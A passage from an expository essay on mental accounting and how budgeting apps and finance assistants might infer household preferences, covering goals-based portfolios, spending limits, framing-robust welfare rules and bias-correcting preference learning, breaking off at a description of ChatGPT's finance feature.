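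*The Red and the Black* (Prelec and Loewenstein, 1998) argues that people feel a *pain of paying* at the time, in addition to the standard cost of giving up whatever else the money could have bought, so a ticking meter spoils some of a taxi ride. A passenger who chooses a fixed fare of $22 over a metered one that usually comes to $20 may therefore be paying $2 for a more pleasant journey. *A Model of Mental Accounting and Reference Price Adaptation* combines reference prices and payments in one account, and explains the preference for flat rates and for paying in advance.

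If the pain of paying is real, a measure of how good the ride was should include it. But Prelec and Loewenstein also think the pain is useful, because people need to be aware of what they are paying to spend well. A designer who considered only the pain would make every payment invisible, and customers might then buy things they would have turned down if they had noticed the price.

### Investing by goal

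Goals-based investing takes people's separate accounts as given. In *Portfolio Optimization with Mental Accounts*, Das, Markowitz and colleagues (2010) ask an investor to divide her savings between goals. For each goal, she names a minimum return and the highest chance of missing it that she will accept. Software then finds the portfolio that meets this limit with the highest expected return.

In their example, she can buy a safe bond and two stocks, one much riskier than the other.

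| Goal and share of savings | Her limit | Expected return | Standard deviation | Share in the bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement, 60% | At most a 5% chance of losing more than 10% | 10.23% | 12.30% | 54% |
| Education, 20% | At most a 15% chance of losing more than 5% | 12.18% | 16.57% | 38% |
| Bequest, 20% | At most a 20% chance of losing more than 15% | 26.35% | 49.13% | −79% |
| All three together | None stated | 13.84% | 20.32% | 24% |

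The negative share means *short selling*. The bequest account borrows bonds and sells them to buy more stocks.

In Markowitz's standard theory of investment, an investor chooses by the expected return and variance of her whole portfolio. Das and colleagues prove that each limit in the table is equivalent to a level of risk aversion in that theory, about 3.8 for retirement, 2.7 for education and 0.9 for the bequest. Each account is therefore *efficient*, meaning that no other portfolio offers a higher expected return at the same risk. A mixture of efficient portfolios is also efficient if short selling is allowed, so keeping separate accounts does not lower her expected return for the total risk she takes.

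If the investor cannot sell short in any account, the combined portfolio returns 13.31%, compared with 13.43% for a single portfolio with the same risk. The gap of 0.12 percentage points is $120 a year on savings of $100,000. Das and colleagues also tried many pairs of accounts with different levels of risk aversion. The return per unit of risk fell by less than 6% in the worst case and by much less than 1% on average.

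By comparison, misjudging an investor's risk aversion by 20% costs between 0.11 and 0.23 percentage points in their example. So using separate accounts can leave investors better off overall if they describe their goals more accurately than their general attitude to risk. Das and colleagues find this plausible but assume it rather than test it on investors. Later work is mixed. Alexander, Baptista and Yan (2017), in *Portfolio selection with mental accounts and estimation risk*, allow for uncertainty about the returns themselves and find that the account portfolios notably outperform standard ones for a wide range of goals. Baptista (2012), in *Portfolio selection with mental accounts and background risk*, objects that the original model ignores risks outside the portfolio, such as losing a job.

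An analyst who treated her money as a single purse and saw only the combined portfolio would infer a risk aversion of about 2.2, which does not match her risk aversion for any of the three goals. If an adviser then invested her retirement money in the same mixture, it would have a 12% chance of losing more than 10%, well above the 5% maximum she had set.

Separate accounts cost little when people use them to divide investments, but other uses can cost much more. The woman with the inheritance pays an extra 5% on the $10,000 she borrows, about forty times the 0.12% in the portfolio example.

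### Labels that someone else chose

Thaler asked 87 students to compare pairs of men whose gains or losses came to the same total. Of these students, 56 thought that a man who won $50 in one lottery and $25 in another would be happier than a man who won $75 at once, and 66 thought that two tax bills would upset someone more than a single bill for the same amount. Sellers therefore have good reason to list benefits separately and combine charges into a single payment.

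The deal term is even easier to exploit. A shop that always charges $60 for the coat can print "was $100" on the tag, and the shopper will pay $60 for something worth $50 to her. A recommender that maximised her utility with this term included would score higher by showing her more crossed-out prices.

Defenders of the preference reading can reply that our concerns are still our own even though other people suggest most of them. The woman's mother chose the label on the inheritance. Morduch describes a bank in the Philippines that offered an account with restricted withdrawals and gave savers a certificate on which they wrote what they were saving for. Women's savings rose sharply, though men's did not. In rural India, researchers put labourers' savings in sealed envelopes. The labourers saved more when the researchers added a photograph of their children, whom the labourers already cared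 about.

A fair way to separate these cases is to ask whether the person would still care about the label if she knew who had chosen it and why. The labourers probably would. The shopper would stop enjoying the bargain once she learned that the coat had never cost $100, so a model of what is good for her should leave that pleasure out. This test answers the objection, but it means that an analyst cannot infer such preferences from spending alone.

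### Labels that depend on the description

Some label effects fade when people see the same money described differently, as with the lost theatre ticket. Suppose the woman's bank renames her "Education" account "Savings", and she then buys the car with that money. Then m measured her response to the account's name rather than her respect for her mother's wishes, and any forecast based on m fails once the name changes.

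One reply is to count a label as part of a person's preferences only if it still affects her choices when the money is described differently. If she remembers where the money came from, a new heading in the app should make no difference to her.

The economist Robert Sugden gives a more radical reply in *The Community of Advantage* (2018), arguing that rational people need not have one consistent set of preferences that stays the same however their options are described. He would judge economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people to get what they want, when they want it, at prices they are willing to pay. More opportunity is good for someone even if she would have wanted something else on another day. On this view, the woman made no mistake under either heading, and nobody has to work out which choice showed her true preference.

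Sugden's argument is a strong reason to respect what people do with labelled money, but a weak reason to add m to a utility function. Using a utility function assumes that a person's preferences are consistent. If they are not, m may help to forecast her spending under one heading, but it does not measure a stable taste. On Sugden's view, it would be better to let her name the account herself and keep the money available for either use.

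### A term for every label

With ten labels and twenty kinds of purchase, m can take 200 different values, and an analyst free to choose them all can fit almost any spending record. Saying that the woman borrowed because m was low adds nothing to the fact that she borrowed. Morduch cites George Stigler and Gary Becker, who urged economists in 1977 to keep looking for explanations in prices and incomes before turning to differences in taste.

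The analyst can avoid this problem by restricting m before looking at the data, for example by allowing one value for all purchases that fit the purpose of the inheritance and another for all those that don't. The model can then be tested. Since the woman borrowed at 9% for the car, it predicts that she will also borrow for a new boiler if she can get a loan at 6%, because avoiding the inheritance would now cost her less. If she pays for the boiler from the inheritance instead, the model is wrong, and the analyst shouldn't add a special value for boilers to make it fit.

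If she does borrow for the boiler, the label affects her spending consistently, but this may still not be because of a preference. She might wrongly believe that her mother's request is legally binding, which would produce the same two loans and the same m until a solicitor corrected her.

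## Treating separate accounts as constraints

The Bakers, one of the three invented households, limit themselves to $200 of restaurant spending because they tend to overspend when they eat out. On the constraint reading, many real accounts are also limits that people adopt for a reason. If so, a model should estimate tastes within those limits, and a budgeting app shouldn't advise breaking one merely because another dollar would buy more elsewhere.

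The limit leaves the Bakers about $28 a month worse off than if they spent their ideal $300. But without it they wouldn't spend $300. If they spent $450, they would be about $46 a month worse off than the ideal by the same measure, so the limit would leave them $18 a month better off. It is worth keeping if they would otherwise spend more than about $415. An app can't learn what they would otherwise spend from months in which the limit held.

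A model can still learn a lot about the Bakers' tastes. A noodle dinner and a sushi dinner come out of the same $200, so the Bakers compare them at the same λ, and their choice shows which they prefer at those prices. Totals are harder to interpret. Suppose another household with a $200 limit would like to spend $150, $300, $180 and $260 in four months, but its record shows $150, $200, $180 and $200. A model should treat the $150 and the $180 as what the household wanted to spend, and each $200 as "at least $200". Averaging the recorded amounts gives $182.50 a month, but the household wanted to spend an average of $222.50.

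How far a system should respect a limit depends on the reason for the limit, and tests for separate accounts don't reveal that reason. Blow and Crawford deliberately take no stand on how accounts arise. Other economists have proposed several explanations, which have different consequences for software.

### Limits against overspending

The classic explanation for separate accounts is self-control. *Choice Simplification* (Kőszegi and Matějka, 2020) summarises Shefrin and Thaler's 1988 model, which divides a person into a "planner", who cares about the future, and a "doer", who wants to consume too much now. The model assumes that people can separate their money into current spendable income, current assets and future income, and that they spend a different share of an extra dollar from each. It therefore predicts that how much an extra $1,000 changes a person's spending depends on which account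 receives it. But it doesn't explain why someone would have one limit for restaurants and another for clothes.

Galperti (2019), in *A theory of personal budgeting*, offers an explanation. A consumer called Ann has present bias. Before she knows what she will want this month, she can set a savings floor, a cap on each kind of spending, or both. In an invented version with $1,000 of income, her utility when she plans is

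r₁ ln(c₁) + r₂ ln(c₂) + ln(s),

where c₁ is restaurant spending, c₂ is clothes spending and s is savings. Each r is 0.5 in a month when that category appeals to her and 0.2 otherwise. When she comes to spend, she multiplies ln(s) by β, a number below 1, so she saves less than she planned.

If both categories appeal to her, she plans to save $500. If only restaurants do, she plans to save $588 and spend $294 on restaurants. A savings floor of $500 suits the first kind of month but is too low for the second. The table shows, to the nearest dollar, what she does in a month when only restaurants appeal to her.

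| Ann's rules | Weak bias (β = 0.8) | Strong bias (β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Savings floor of $500 | Restaurants $333, clothes $133, savings $533 | Restaurants $357, clothes $143, savings $500 |
| The same floor and a $294 restaurant cap | Restaurants $294, clothes $141, savings $565 | Restaurants $294, clothes $206, savings $500 |

With a weak bias, the cap cuts her restaurant spending by $39, and $31 of that goes into savings because she doesn't much want more clothes. With a strong bias, she never saves more than the floor requires. The cap then moves $63 from restaurants to clothes and adds nothing to her savings, so she is better off without it.

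Galperti proves that this pattern holds generally if the goods are suitable substitutes and Ann is unsure which she will want. The best plan includes category caps when her bias is weak enough and uses only a savings floor when it is strong enough. If she knew her relative tastes in advance, a floor alone would usually be best.

A strict restaurant budget may therefore be a sign of a mild spending problem, and isn't evidence of a severe one. Galperti cites a survey by Antonides and colleagues (2011) in which people with a short-term outlook were less likely to budget than people with a long-term outlook. In the theory, people budget to raise their savings rather than to avoid a particular temptation, which explains why they also cap spending on harmless things such as blue jeans. However, people with a strong bias may budget less because they can't keep to a budget. Galperti assumes that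 everyone keeps to their plans, which isn't true of the British app users who overspent their eating-out budgets by 34%.

Software can supply the enforcement that a limit of this kind lacks. If Ann asks to raise her restaurant cap while she is looking at a menu, the request is weak evidence that the cap is wrong, because she set it to restrain herself at such moments. An app could delay any increase until the following month.

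An analyst also has to decide which of Ann's preferences to infer. Even in a month when no limit affects her, she saves less than she planned, so her total spending is higher than she would endorse. The split between restaurants and clothes is more reliable because her preference about it is the same when she plans as when she spends. The analyst can therefore infer that preference from any month in which neither cap affects her.

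### Limits that save thinking

Kőszegi and Matějka explain budgets without any self-control problem. Their consumer doesn't know exactly how much she will enjoy each good this month, and finding out takes effort. In the simplest version there are two goods, and she can learn one thing about her tastes, x₁ and x₂. She can learn either taste alone, the difference between them or their sum. What she loses through ignorance is proportional to

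var(x₁ − x₂)/(1 − θ) + var(x₁ + x₂)/(1 + θ),

where "var" is the uncertainty that remains and θ measures how well one good can replace the other. If θ = 0.5, uncertainty about the difference counts three times as much as uncertainty about the sum. She therefore thinks about whether she would prefer a French or a Chinese dinner, and not about whether this is a good month for eating out. Her choice of restaurant varies, but her total spending on restaurants stays fixed.

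With many goods, the model predicts that the closest substitutes will share a budget and that people for whom attention takes more effort will have narrower budgets. If every concert in town is unusually good this month, a consumer who budgets this way will on average spend no more on entertainment than usual, although she would spend more if her attention were unlimited.

The theory also predicts when people will budget in dollars and when in quantities. A 10% price rise cuts the quantity bought by about 10% if spending is fixed, and not at all if the quantity is fixed. A dollar budget is therefore closer to the ideal response when that response is more than half as large as the price change, and a quantity budget is closer when it is smaller. This may explain why the British app users seemed to plan for a certain amount of fuel, since drivers can't easily adjust their mileage when the price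 changes. Kőszegi and Matějka suggest that a rich person with little free time might similarly allow herself two nights out a month, whatever they cost.

A person who budgets to save attention sets each category's total at the best level given what she already knows, and goes wrong only by failing to respond to surprises. She therefore spends the right amount on average, which makes her average spending good evidence of her tastes, but her response to an unexpectedly good month of concerts isn't. To learn how readily she replaces one good with another, an analyst should use changes she knew about beforehand, such as a move to a town with better restaurants, because in the model her average response to these is the same as if her attention were unlimited. The Bakers don't fit this explanation, since they spend $200 every month when their ideal is $300.

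A limit that exists to save attention may lose its purpose when software does the tracking. If an app detects that three of a customer's favourite bands are playing in March, it can suggest moving $60 to entertainment from a category where she needs it less. But the effort in this theory includes working out what she would enjoy, so an app that tracks prices and balances removes only part of it. Kőszegi and Matějka predict that people will let category totals vary more as attention takes less effort. A sensible app would keep the budgets as the default and offer to adjust them.

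### Limits that hold down prices

Budgets may also protect buyers from sellers. Suppose a cinema has plenty of empty seats, so another customer costs it nothing. One customer spends $40 a month on tickets whatever they cost. At $10 she buys four, at $20 she buys two, and the cinema receives

p × (b/p) = b = $40

either way, so it gains nothing by charging more. Another customer wants to see four films a month and will pay up to $20 for each. The cinema receives $40 from him at $10 a ticket and $80 at $20, so it has every reason to charge $20.

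Burgh and colleagues argue that mental accounting can therefore be worthwhile even for a perfectly patient person. A buyer is safe from this kind of price rise if her spending on the category never increases with its price. A fixed dollar budget meets this condition and lets her consume more at high prices than any other rule that does so at no greater cost.

A person who redivides her money whenever prices change can be equally safe, depending on σ, which measures how readily she replaces one category with another. In Burgh and colleagues' worked example, she has $100 to divide between two categories. One category costs $1 a unit. A single seller with 50 units and no costs supplies the other, and he can charge at most $9.

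| Seller's price | Revenue from a fixed $50 budget | Revenue from a flexible buyer, σ = 0.5 | Revenue from a flexible buyer, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| $4 | $50 | $66.70 | $20 |
| $9 | $50 | $75 | $10 |

If σ is 2, the seller does best at $1. If σ is 0.5, he charges $9, sells about 8 units and leaves the other 42 unsold, and the buyer's utility is 12.5 instead of the 50 she would have at $1. If σ is 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, she spends the same amount at every price. A flexible budget therefore removes the seller's motive to raise prices when σ is 1 or more, and only people with a lower σ need a rigid budget.

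The example depends heavily on the seller having no costs. He earns $50 from the fixed budget at any price between $1 and $9, and Burgh and colleagues assume that he picks $1. They acknowledge that if each unit costs him something, he will prefer to charge more and sell less. Even a cost of 10 cents a unit would lead him to charge $9. The buyer with the fixed budget would then get fewer than 6 units and a utility of 10, less than the flexible buyer's 12.5, although her budget would still stop the seller from taking more than $50. Restaurants have substantial costs per meal, so the argument suits cinemas and digital goods better than the household's $200 for meals.

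A budget also gives no protection if it is too large. Someone who budgets $200 a month for restaurants and never wants more than eight meals will buy all eight at any price up to $25. And a shop that charges everyone the same price won't lower it just because one customer has a budget. The argument is strongest when many customers budget or when the seller quotes each customer a separate price.

Enough competition removes the motive for setting budgets in advance. Suppose a buyer has two categories, and one of them will turn out to be worth $3 a unit to her and the other $1. If she fixes her budgets in advance, she pays the competitive price of $1 and gets $2 of value per dollar on average. If she waits, she can spend everything on the better category, but she pays a marked-up price. In Burgh and colleagues' model, that price would be $3 with one seller, $2 with two and $1.50 with four. Budgeting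 leaves her better off with two or three sellers, makes no difference with four and leaves her worse off with more. With very many sellers, waiting would give her almost $3 of value per dollar. The model therefore predicts tighter budgets where there are fewer sellers, but Burgh and colleagues present no data to test this.

If a budget does serve this purpose, an app can defeat it by raising the budget to match higher prices. Suppose meals rise from $20 to $25 and the app raises the restaurant budget from $200 to $250 so that the household can keep eating out ten times a month. The budget now holds the number of meals fixed instead of the dollars spent, and restaurants would gain from raising their prices again.

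### Limits that two people share

Some spending limits are part of an arrangement with another person. In much of Africa, husbands and wives farm separate plots and often grow different crops, which do well in different weather. Duflo and Udry (2004), in *Intrahousehold Resource Allocation in Côte d’Ivoire*, used these differences to test whether families pool their money. Suppose good rain lets a family spend an extra $100 in each of two years, first through the wife's crops and then through the husband's. If the family pooled its money and had stable tastes, it would buy the same kinds of things both times.

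Duflo and Udry found that families did not pool their income. When rain favoured women's crops, families spent more of the same total on food. Men grow almost all the yams, and strong social norms restrict what they may do with the profits. When rain raised yam income, the extra money went to education and food, not to private goods such as alcohol and tobacco. Secrecy is unlikely to explain the lack of pooling, because everyone in the family can see the rain.

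Differences between the spouses' tastes don't fully explain the results either, because how the money was spent depended on its source as well as on who earned it. An analyst who saw only how a man spent his yam money might conclude that he doesn't care for tobacco, when he may buy it with other income. He may also have come to share the norm, in which case following it is partly a preference.

Suppose a couple agree that her salary pays for the mortgage and school fees and his pays for everything else. Their agreement is not quite a mental account, because either of them can object if the other breaks it. An assistant linked only to her account sees a high-interest credit-card debt and $2,000 set aside for school fees. Using the $2,000 to pay off the debt would save interest, but her husband is relying on that money. The assistant can point out the saving, but it needs both partners' consent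 before it moves the money, however sure it is that the couple would be better off.

### Do people want limits?

Experiments with savings accounts show that some people choose limits when they don't have to. The Philippine account that Morduch describes comes from *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* by Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006). They offered a bank's customers an account that locked up their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. A single-purse consumer with no self-control problem would have no use for such an account. A substantial minority of the customers opened one, and savings rose among those who received the offer. Women whose answers to questions about choosing between money now and money later suggested present bias were more likely to accept.

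In *Why Don't the Poor Save More?* (2013), Dupas and Robinson tested several ways of saving for health costs in Kenya. Having a safe place to keep money was enough to help people save. Earmarking the money for health helped only when the savings were for emergencies, or when friends and relatives often asked the saver for money. A limit on how money can be used can therefore be useful as a reason to refuse such requests.

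These experiments only partly support the constraint reading. A bank or a locked box enforced the limits in them, but the Bakers have to enforce theirs themselves. The Philippine account is also more like Ann's savings floor than her restaurant cap. Because many people turned the limits down or gained nothing from the earmark, an app shouldn't impose either on everybody.

### Limits that have outlived their reason

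Many budgets may be inherited habits. The Coles set their $200 limit when they had less money, and an adult may still follow her parents' rule about never spending savings on holidays. If nobody can say what a limit is for, treating it as a constraint could preserve a mistake.

A reasonable reply is that people can follow a useful rule without being able to explain it. Kőszegi and Matějka think it more realistic that people find workable budgets by trial and error, and make a habit of the ones that served them well, than that they solve the model's equations. Zhang and colleagues also describe people adjusting their limits after spending too much or too little.

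But this reply doesn't cover the Coles. They spend exactly $200 every month, so nothing prompts them to reconsider. The longer they keep to the limit, the more deliberate the limit looks in their spending record.

An app could respond by encouraging everyone to review their budgets often, but Pretnar and colleagues warn that alerts about overspending could lead people to raise their budgets just to avoid the discomfort of missing them, which would lower their savings. In their estimates, how closely a customer came to rational budgeting was unrelated to her income or savings rate, so an app can't use either to identify the people who would benefit from a review.

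The app would do better to look for changes in the possible reasons for a limit. A doubled salary, a divorce, or a new competitor in a town with one cinema could remove the reason for a budget, so any of these is a good time to ask whether the person would set the same limit today. If she would, the app should keep it, even if another dollar would buy more elsewhere.

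## Treating separate accounts as biases to correct

The Coles would drop their $200 restaurant limit if they noticed what they were giving up because of it. On the bias reading, many separate accounts are like theirs. They keep people from options they would prefer, so purchases reflect tastes inaccurately. A model should therefore estimate the distortion and remove it, much as a doctor whose scales read two kilos too heavy subtracts two kilos.

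### Correcting for a voucher

Suppose the household with $1,000 a month gets another $100 from an employer, as cash in some months and as a restaurant voucher in others. The voucher should act like cash, because the household would spend more than $100 on restaurants anyway, but it spends $220 on restaurants in cash months and $260 in voucher months.

The analyst starts by writing down how the household decides, with a number for the suspected bias. If a is the household's restaurant weight, its restaurant spending in a voucher month is

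1,100a + 100κ(1 − a).

When κ = 0, the household treats the voucher as cash. When κ = 1, it spends the whole voucher on extra meals.

The cash months give a = 220/1,100 = 0.2. In the voucher months, 260 = 220 + 80κ, so κ = 0.5. This comparison works because the label changed while the options stayed the same. If the vouchers came only in December, the extra $40 might instead reflect a taste for eating out at Christmas.

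The analyst then sets κ to zero and recalculates the voucher month, which gives $220. A budgeting app that used this result would treat the other $40 as a mistake.

The first two steps show that the label changes spending by $40. But treating the voucher month as the mistaken one is a further assumption, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed we can't infer from behaviour alone. Someone who believed that people wrongly deny themselves evenings out until they get a voucher could correct the cash months instead, and estimate the household's true restaurant share at about 24%.

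The method also needs variation that many records lack. The Coles spend $200 every month under the same limit, so their bias can't be estimated from their records. An app would have to create the variation, for example by showing a random half of its users their full balance before they book a table.

### Keeping what holds in every frame

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, offer a way to avoid deciding which month's choices are mistaken. Under their rule, option x is better for someone than option y if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the *frame*. A frame is a feature of the situation that may affect her choice but not how good the options are for her. If she chooses x in one frame and y in another, the rule doesn't rank them.

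Suppose that in each kind of month, the household prefers restaurant spending closer to the amount it chose. Then in both frames it prefers $220 to $180 and $260 to $300, so the rule can rank those pairs. But it can't rank $220 against $260, or any two amounts in between. An app that followed the rule could advise the household not to spend $300, but would have no grounds for steering it from $260 to $220.

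Bernheim and Rangel prove that these rankings never form a cycle, and that any rule that ranked more options would sometimes overrule a choice. They also show that ignoring small inconsistencies gives nearly the right answer. With the same kind of utility function as before, the voucher household loses about $4 a month if it spends $260 when $220 is ideal, or $220 when $260 is ideal. An app that can't determine which amount is ideal would therefore do little harm by leaving the household's spending alone.

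Applying the rule still requires deciding what counts as a frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would mean the same thing if somebody else made the choice. A car is red whoever picks it, so colour is a feature of the car. When a person decides is part of the act of choosing, so it is a frame.

If a bank clerk had made the payment for the woman who inherited $40,000 for her daughter's education, she would still own a car bought with her mother's money. On this test, the source of the money is part of the option, and her reluctance to spend it on a car is a preference. The order in which an app displays her balances is only a frame. A voucher could be a frame, because it may only bring restaurants to mind, or it could be part of the option, because the household may feel bad about using a gift for something else even if someone else does the shopping. Even the cautious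 rule therefore depends partly on whether an account is a preference, though Bernheim and Rangel point out that analysts who use it can at least see where they disagree.

They also let an analyst discard choices made in confusing or manipulative situations. If the household wrongly thought it had to spend the voucher on top of its usual meals, the analyst could drop the voucher months, leaving $220 as the only answer. But the analyst would need evidence of the confusion from outside the spending data.

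### When each person appears in only one frame

Bernheim and Rangel's rule is hard to apply when the analyst has seen a person spend only cash or only a voucher. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows what an analyst can learn by comparing groups.

Suppose an employer gives each of its staff either $100 in cash or a $100 restaurant voucher, and then counts how many go to a $60 dinner. They all spend more than $100 a month on restaurants anyway. In the cash group 40% go, and in the voucher group 65% go. (Goldin and Reck use the same percentages for customers who let a company use their data, with 40% agreeing when they have to opt in and 65% when they have to opt out.) The method makes four assumptions:

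- The label doesn't change which option a person really prefers.
- Chance decides who gets the voucher.
- Anyone who would do the same with cash or a voucher prefers what she does.
- The voucher never makes anyone less likely to go.

It follows that 40% of the staff would go either way, 35% would stay at home either way, and 25% would go only with a voucher. If Y₀ is the share who go with cash and Y₁ the share who go with a voucher, the share of consistent people who prefer the dinner is

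Y₀ / (Y₀ + 1 − Y₁) = 0.40/0.75 ≈ 53%.

The method gives no information about what the other 25% prefer, so the share of all staff who prefer the dinner could be anything from 40% to 65%. If the voucher puts some people off, the fourth assumption fails and the range widens to 5% to 100%.

Applying the 53% to the 25% as well is risky, because their preferences may differ from everyone else's. In Goldin and Reck's pension data, employees whose enrolment depended on the default were more likely than others to prefer being in the plan. Goldin and Reck suggest comparing people with similar characteristics, or randomly changing how well people decide without changing what they want, for example by having some of them memorise a ten-digit number first. The employer could do something similar by showing some staff their full bank balance next to the voucher.

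The third assumption would fail for people like the Coles. If their old limit keeps them at home whether they get cash or a voucher, the method counts them as consistent people who don't want the dinner. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their approach can't detect a bias that affects every frame in the data.

### Do people accept the correction?

A correction is easier to defend if the people it applies to agree with it. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether 110 people, mostly students, agreed with standard rules for choosing between lotteries. They first offered participants general rules, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose A over C". If a participant accepted a rule, it determined a later choice for them, with real money at stake. On average, about 85% accepted each of six standard rules, while about 10% accepted the opposite rules.

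Participants then made their own choices and often broke rules they had accepted. When Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them the conflicts, participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the contradiction in 37%.

The 47% supports correcting people on some rules more than on others. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the data and found only two of the six rules for which people revised their choices more readily to fit the rule than to fit its opposite. One was the A, B and C rule. The other was that removing an option you didn't choose shouldn't change your choice among the rest, and this result held up, with smaller effects, in a new sample of 451 people. For a more complicated rule about mixing lotteries, participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment revised 31% of their choices to fit the rule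 and 31% to fit its opposite. Some people evidently change their answers for reasons other than having seen a mistake.

In a study of hypothetical retirement investments, Benjamin and colleagues checked whether students would revise any choices they were shown. They showed students both conflicting and consistent pairs of choices. The 237 students who attended two sessions revised 46.0% of the conflicting pairs but only 1.9% of the consistent ones. By the end, the share of possible inconsistencies that occurred had fallen from 22.4% to 8.4%. The students weren't just changing whatever appeared on the screen, though they may still have guessed that the researchers wanted consistency.

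The revisions made the students' answers less erratic but did not clearly make them more or less cautious on average. A restaurant limit, however, pushes spending in one direction, so removing it should also change the average.

Students did not become more consistent on one of the principles, which says roughly that a choice shouldn't depend on what could have happened but no longer can. Of those studied, this principle seems the closest to mental accounting. A shopper who enjoys paying $60 for a coat because it might have cost $100 is also comparing her purchase with something that didn't happen. If the parallel is right, people may defend some of their mental accounts even after careful thought.

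None of these experiments asked about budgets or labels. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts "only a handful" of experiments on whether people break such rules by mistake or on purpose. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would offer people the rule "I spend $100 the same way whether it comes as cash or as a voucher", give them chances to break it, and then let them revise either the rule or their spending. The lost-ticket experiments come closest, but Miccoli and Reips didn't show participants their conflicting answers and ask them to reconsider.

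### Algorithms that allow for bias

Computer scientists have built similar corrections into software that learns what people want. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models people who have false beliefs or give in to temptation. In one example, a man sets out for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. A model that assumes he planned well will infer that he likes doughnuts best. The paper's model can also allow for the possibility that he preferred the café but failed to foresee the temptation, and assign a probability to each explanation.

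Correcting for biases requires the programmer to know which ones to include. Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tried instead to have a neural network learn how people plan. The results were mixed. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the network planned less accurately than an exact method, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

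In *Human Irrationality: Both Bad and Good for Reward Inference*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated several biases and found that treating a biased person as rational apart from random noise could be worse than ignoring her behaviour. But an observer who modelled the bias correctly could learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. For example, a man who walks an extra ten minutes to avoid the doughnut shop shows both that doughnuts tempt him and that he would rather not eat them. If he were never tempted, he would take the short route, and an observer would learn less.

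More recent work still requires knowing something about the person in advance. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learns how behaviour relates to rewards from examples in which the rewards are known. To apply this to spending, an analyst would need households whose true tastes were already known. Biechy and colleagues showed that even knowing the exact form of a bias isn't always enough to infer preferences.

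### How a correction can make things worse

A model that ignores a bias has an error as large as the bias, but a model that corrects for the wrong bias can have a larger one. The voucher household spends $260 in a voucher month, $40 more than the $220 that the correction treats as ideal. Subtracting $30 or $50 would leave an error of $10, but subtracting more than $80 would leave a larger error than making no correction.

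Suppose an analyst has data only from the voucher months and assumes that the household spends the whole voucher on extra meals. With κ = 1, the formula gives 260 = 1,000a + 100, so a = 0.16. The analyst concludes that the household would ideally spend 16% of $1,100, or $176, which is $44 too low. A single-purse model would treat the observed $260 as the ideal amount, which is $40 too high. The analyst is right that the label raised spending but overestimates how much, and so makes a slightly larger error than a model that ignores mental accounting.

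Correcting in the wrong direction is much worse. An analyst who has studied the Coles might assume that every restaurant account limits spending to two-thirds of what the household wants. Correcting for this would raise the $260 to $390, an error of $170.

Correcting every household by the average bias can also cause errors, even when the average is accurate. If half of the households treat the voucher as cash and spend $220, while the other half spend all of it on extra meals and reach $300, the average effect of the label is $40. An app that subtracts $40 from everyone will be $40 too low for the first half and $40 too high for the second. Without the correction, it would have been right for the first half and $80 too high for the second. The average error is the same, but the corrected app gives bad advice to households that had no bias. Such differences are realistic, since many households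 in Hastings and Shapiro's petrol data didn't follow the average pattern.

Better data would help an app estimate each household's κ separately. But Goldin and Reck note that conclusions about what is good for people often depend on which model of behaviour the researcher picks, even when the data can hardly distinguish the models. A developer should therefore try several plausible models of the bias and withhold a correction if the models imply different directions for it.

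### Is there a true preference underneath?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, reject the assumption behind correcting biases, which is that inside each person is a rational chooser whose consistent preferences get distorted in the person's actual choices. They argue that psychology gives no reason to believe in such a chooser. Someone could reason perfectly and still want different things in different contexts.

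The voucher household might understand that the voucher frees up $100 of cash, do the sums correctly and have excellent self-control, yet still feel more like going out when it has a restaurant voucher. There would then be no error to correct, and setting κ to zero would replace one of the household's two preferences with the one the analyst favours.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom Benjamin and colleagues cite, replies that economists can talk about a person's underlying preference without believing that a second person lives inside her. They are proposing an account of what matters most to her, which she can accept or reject. On this view, an app should show the household both months and ask which it would rather repeat. This works well for people who settle on one, but it doesn't help with those who see the conflict and keep both choices, as Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants did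 in over a third of cases. For them, Bernheim and Rangel's rule is the better guide because it doesn't require a consistent preference.

Rizzo and Whitman (2020) argue in *Escaping Paternalism* that habits which look like biases when economists study them one at a time may be part of how people regulate themselves. The Bakers' limit on overspending is one example, but a habit of spending more can also work this way. Suppose the couple in the voucher household enjoy their evenings out but always put them off because of work. The voucher gets them out of the house. If an app persuades them to treat it as cash, the label loses its effect but they still procrastinate, so they go out less often than they want.

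An analyst could try to model the procrastination as well, but would then have to estimate two biases and could get either one wrong. It would be simpler for the employer to explain that the voucher has been raising the couple's restaurant spending by $40 a month, and let them choose whether next year's $100 comes as cash or as a voucher. If they choose cash, that supports the correction. If they understand the explanation and still choose the voucher, even though it can't buy anything the cash couldn't, the app should stop counting the $40 as a mistake.

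## What finance assistants and shopping agents do with inferred budgets

People can already connect their bank accounts to a chatbot and ask it what to cut. To answer, the chatbot has to treat some habits as worth keeping and others as worth changing, often based on little more than the transactions and a one-line request.

### What the assistants can see

OpenAI released a finance feature for ChatGPT in May 2026, at first only for Americans on its most expensive personal plan. It has since opened the feature to free users in the US. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that users link their accounts through Plaid, a company that connects apps to more than 12,000 financial institutions. ChatGPT can then read their balances, transactions, investments and debts. Users can also link their credit reports, according to OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT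 can't move money, pay bills or make trades.

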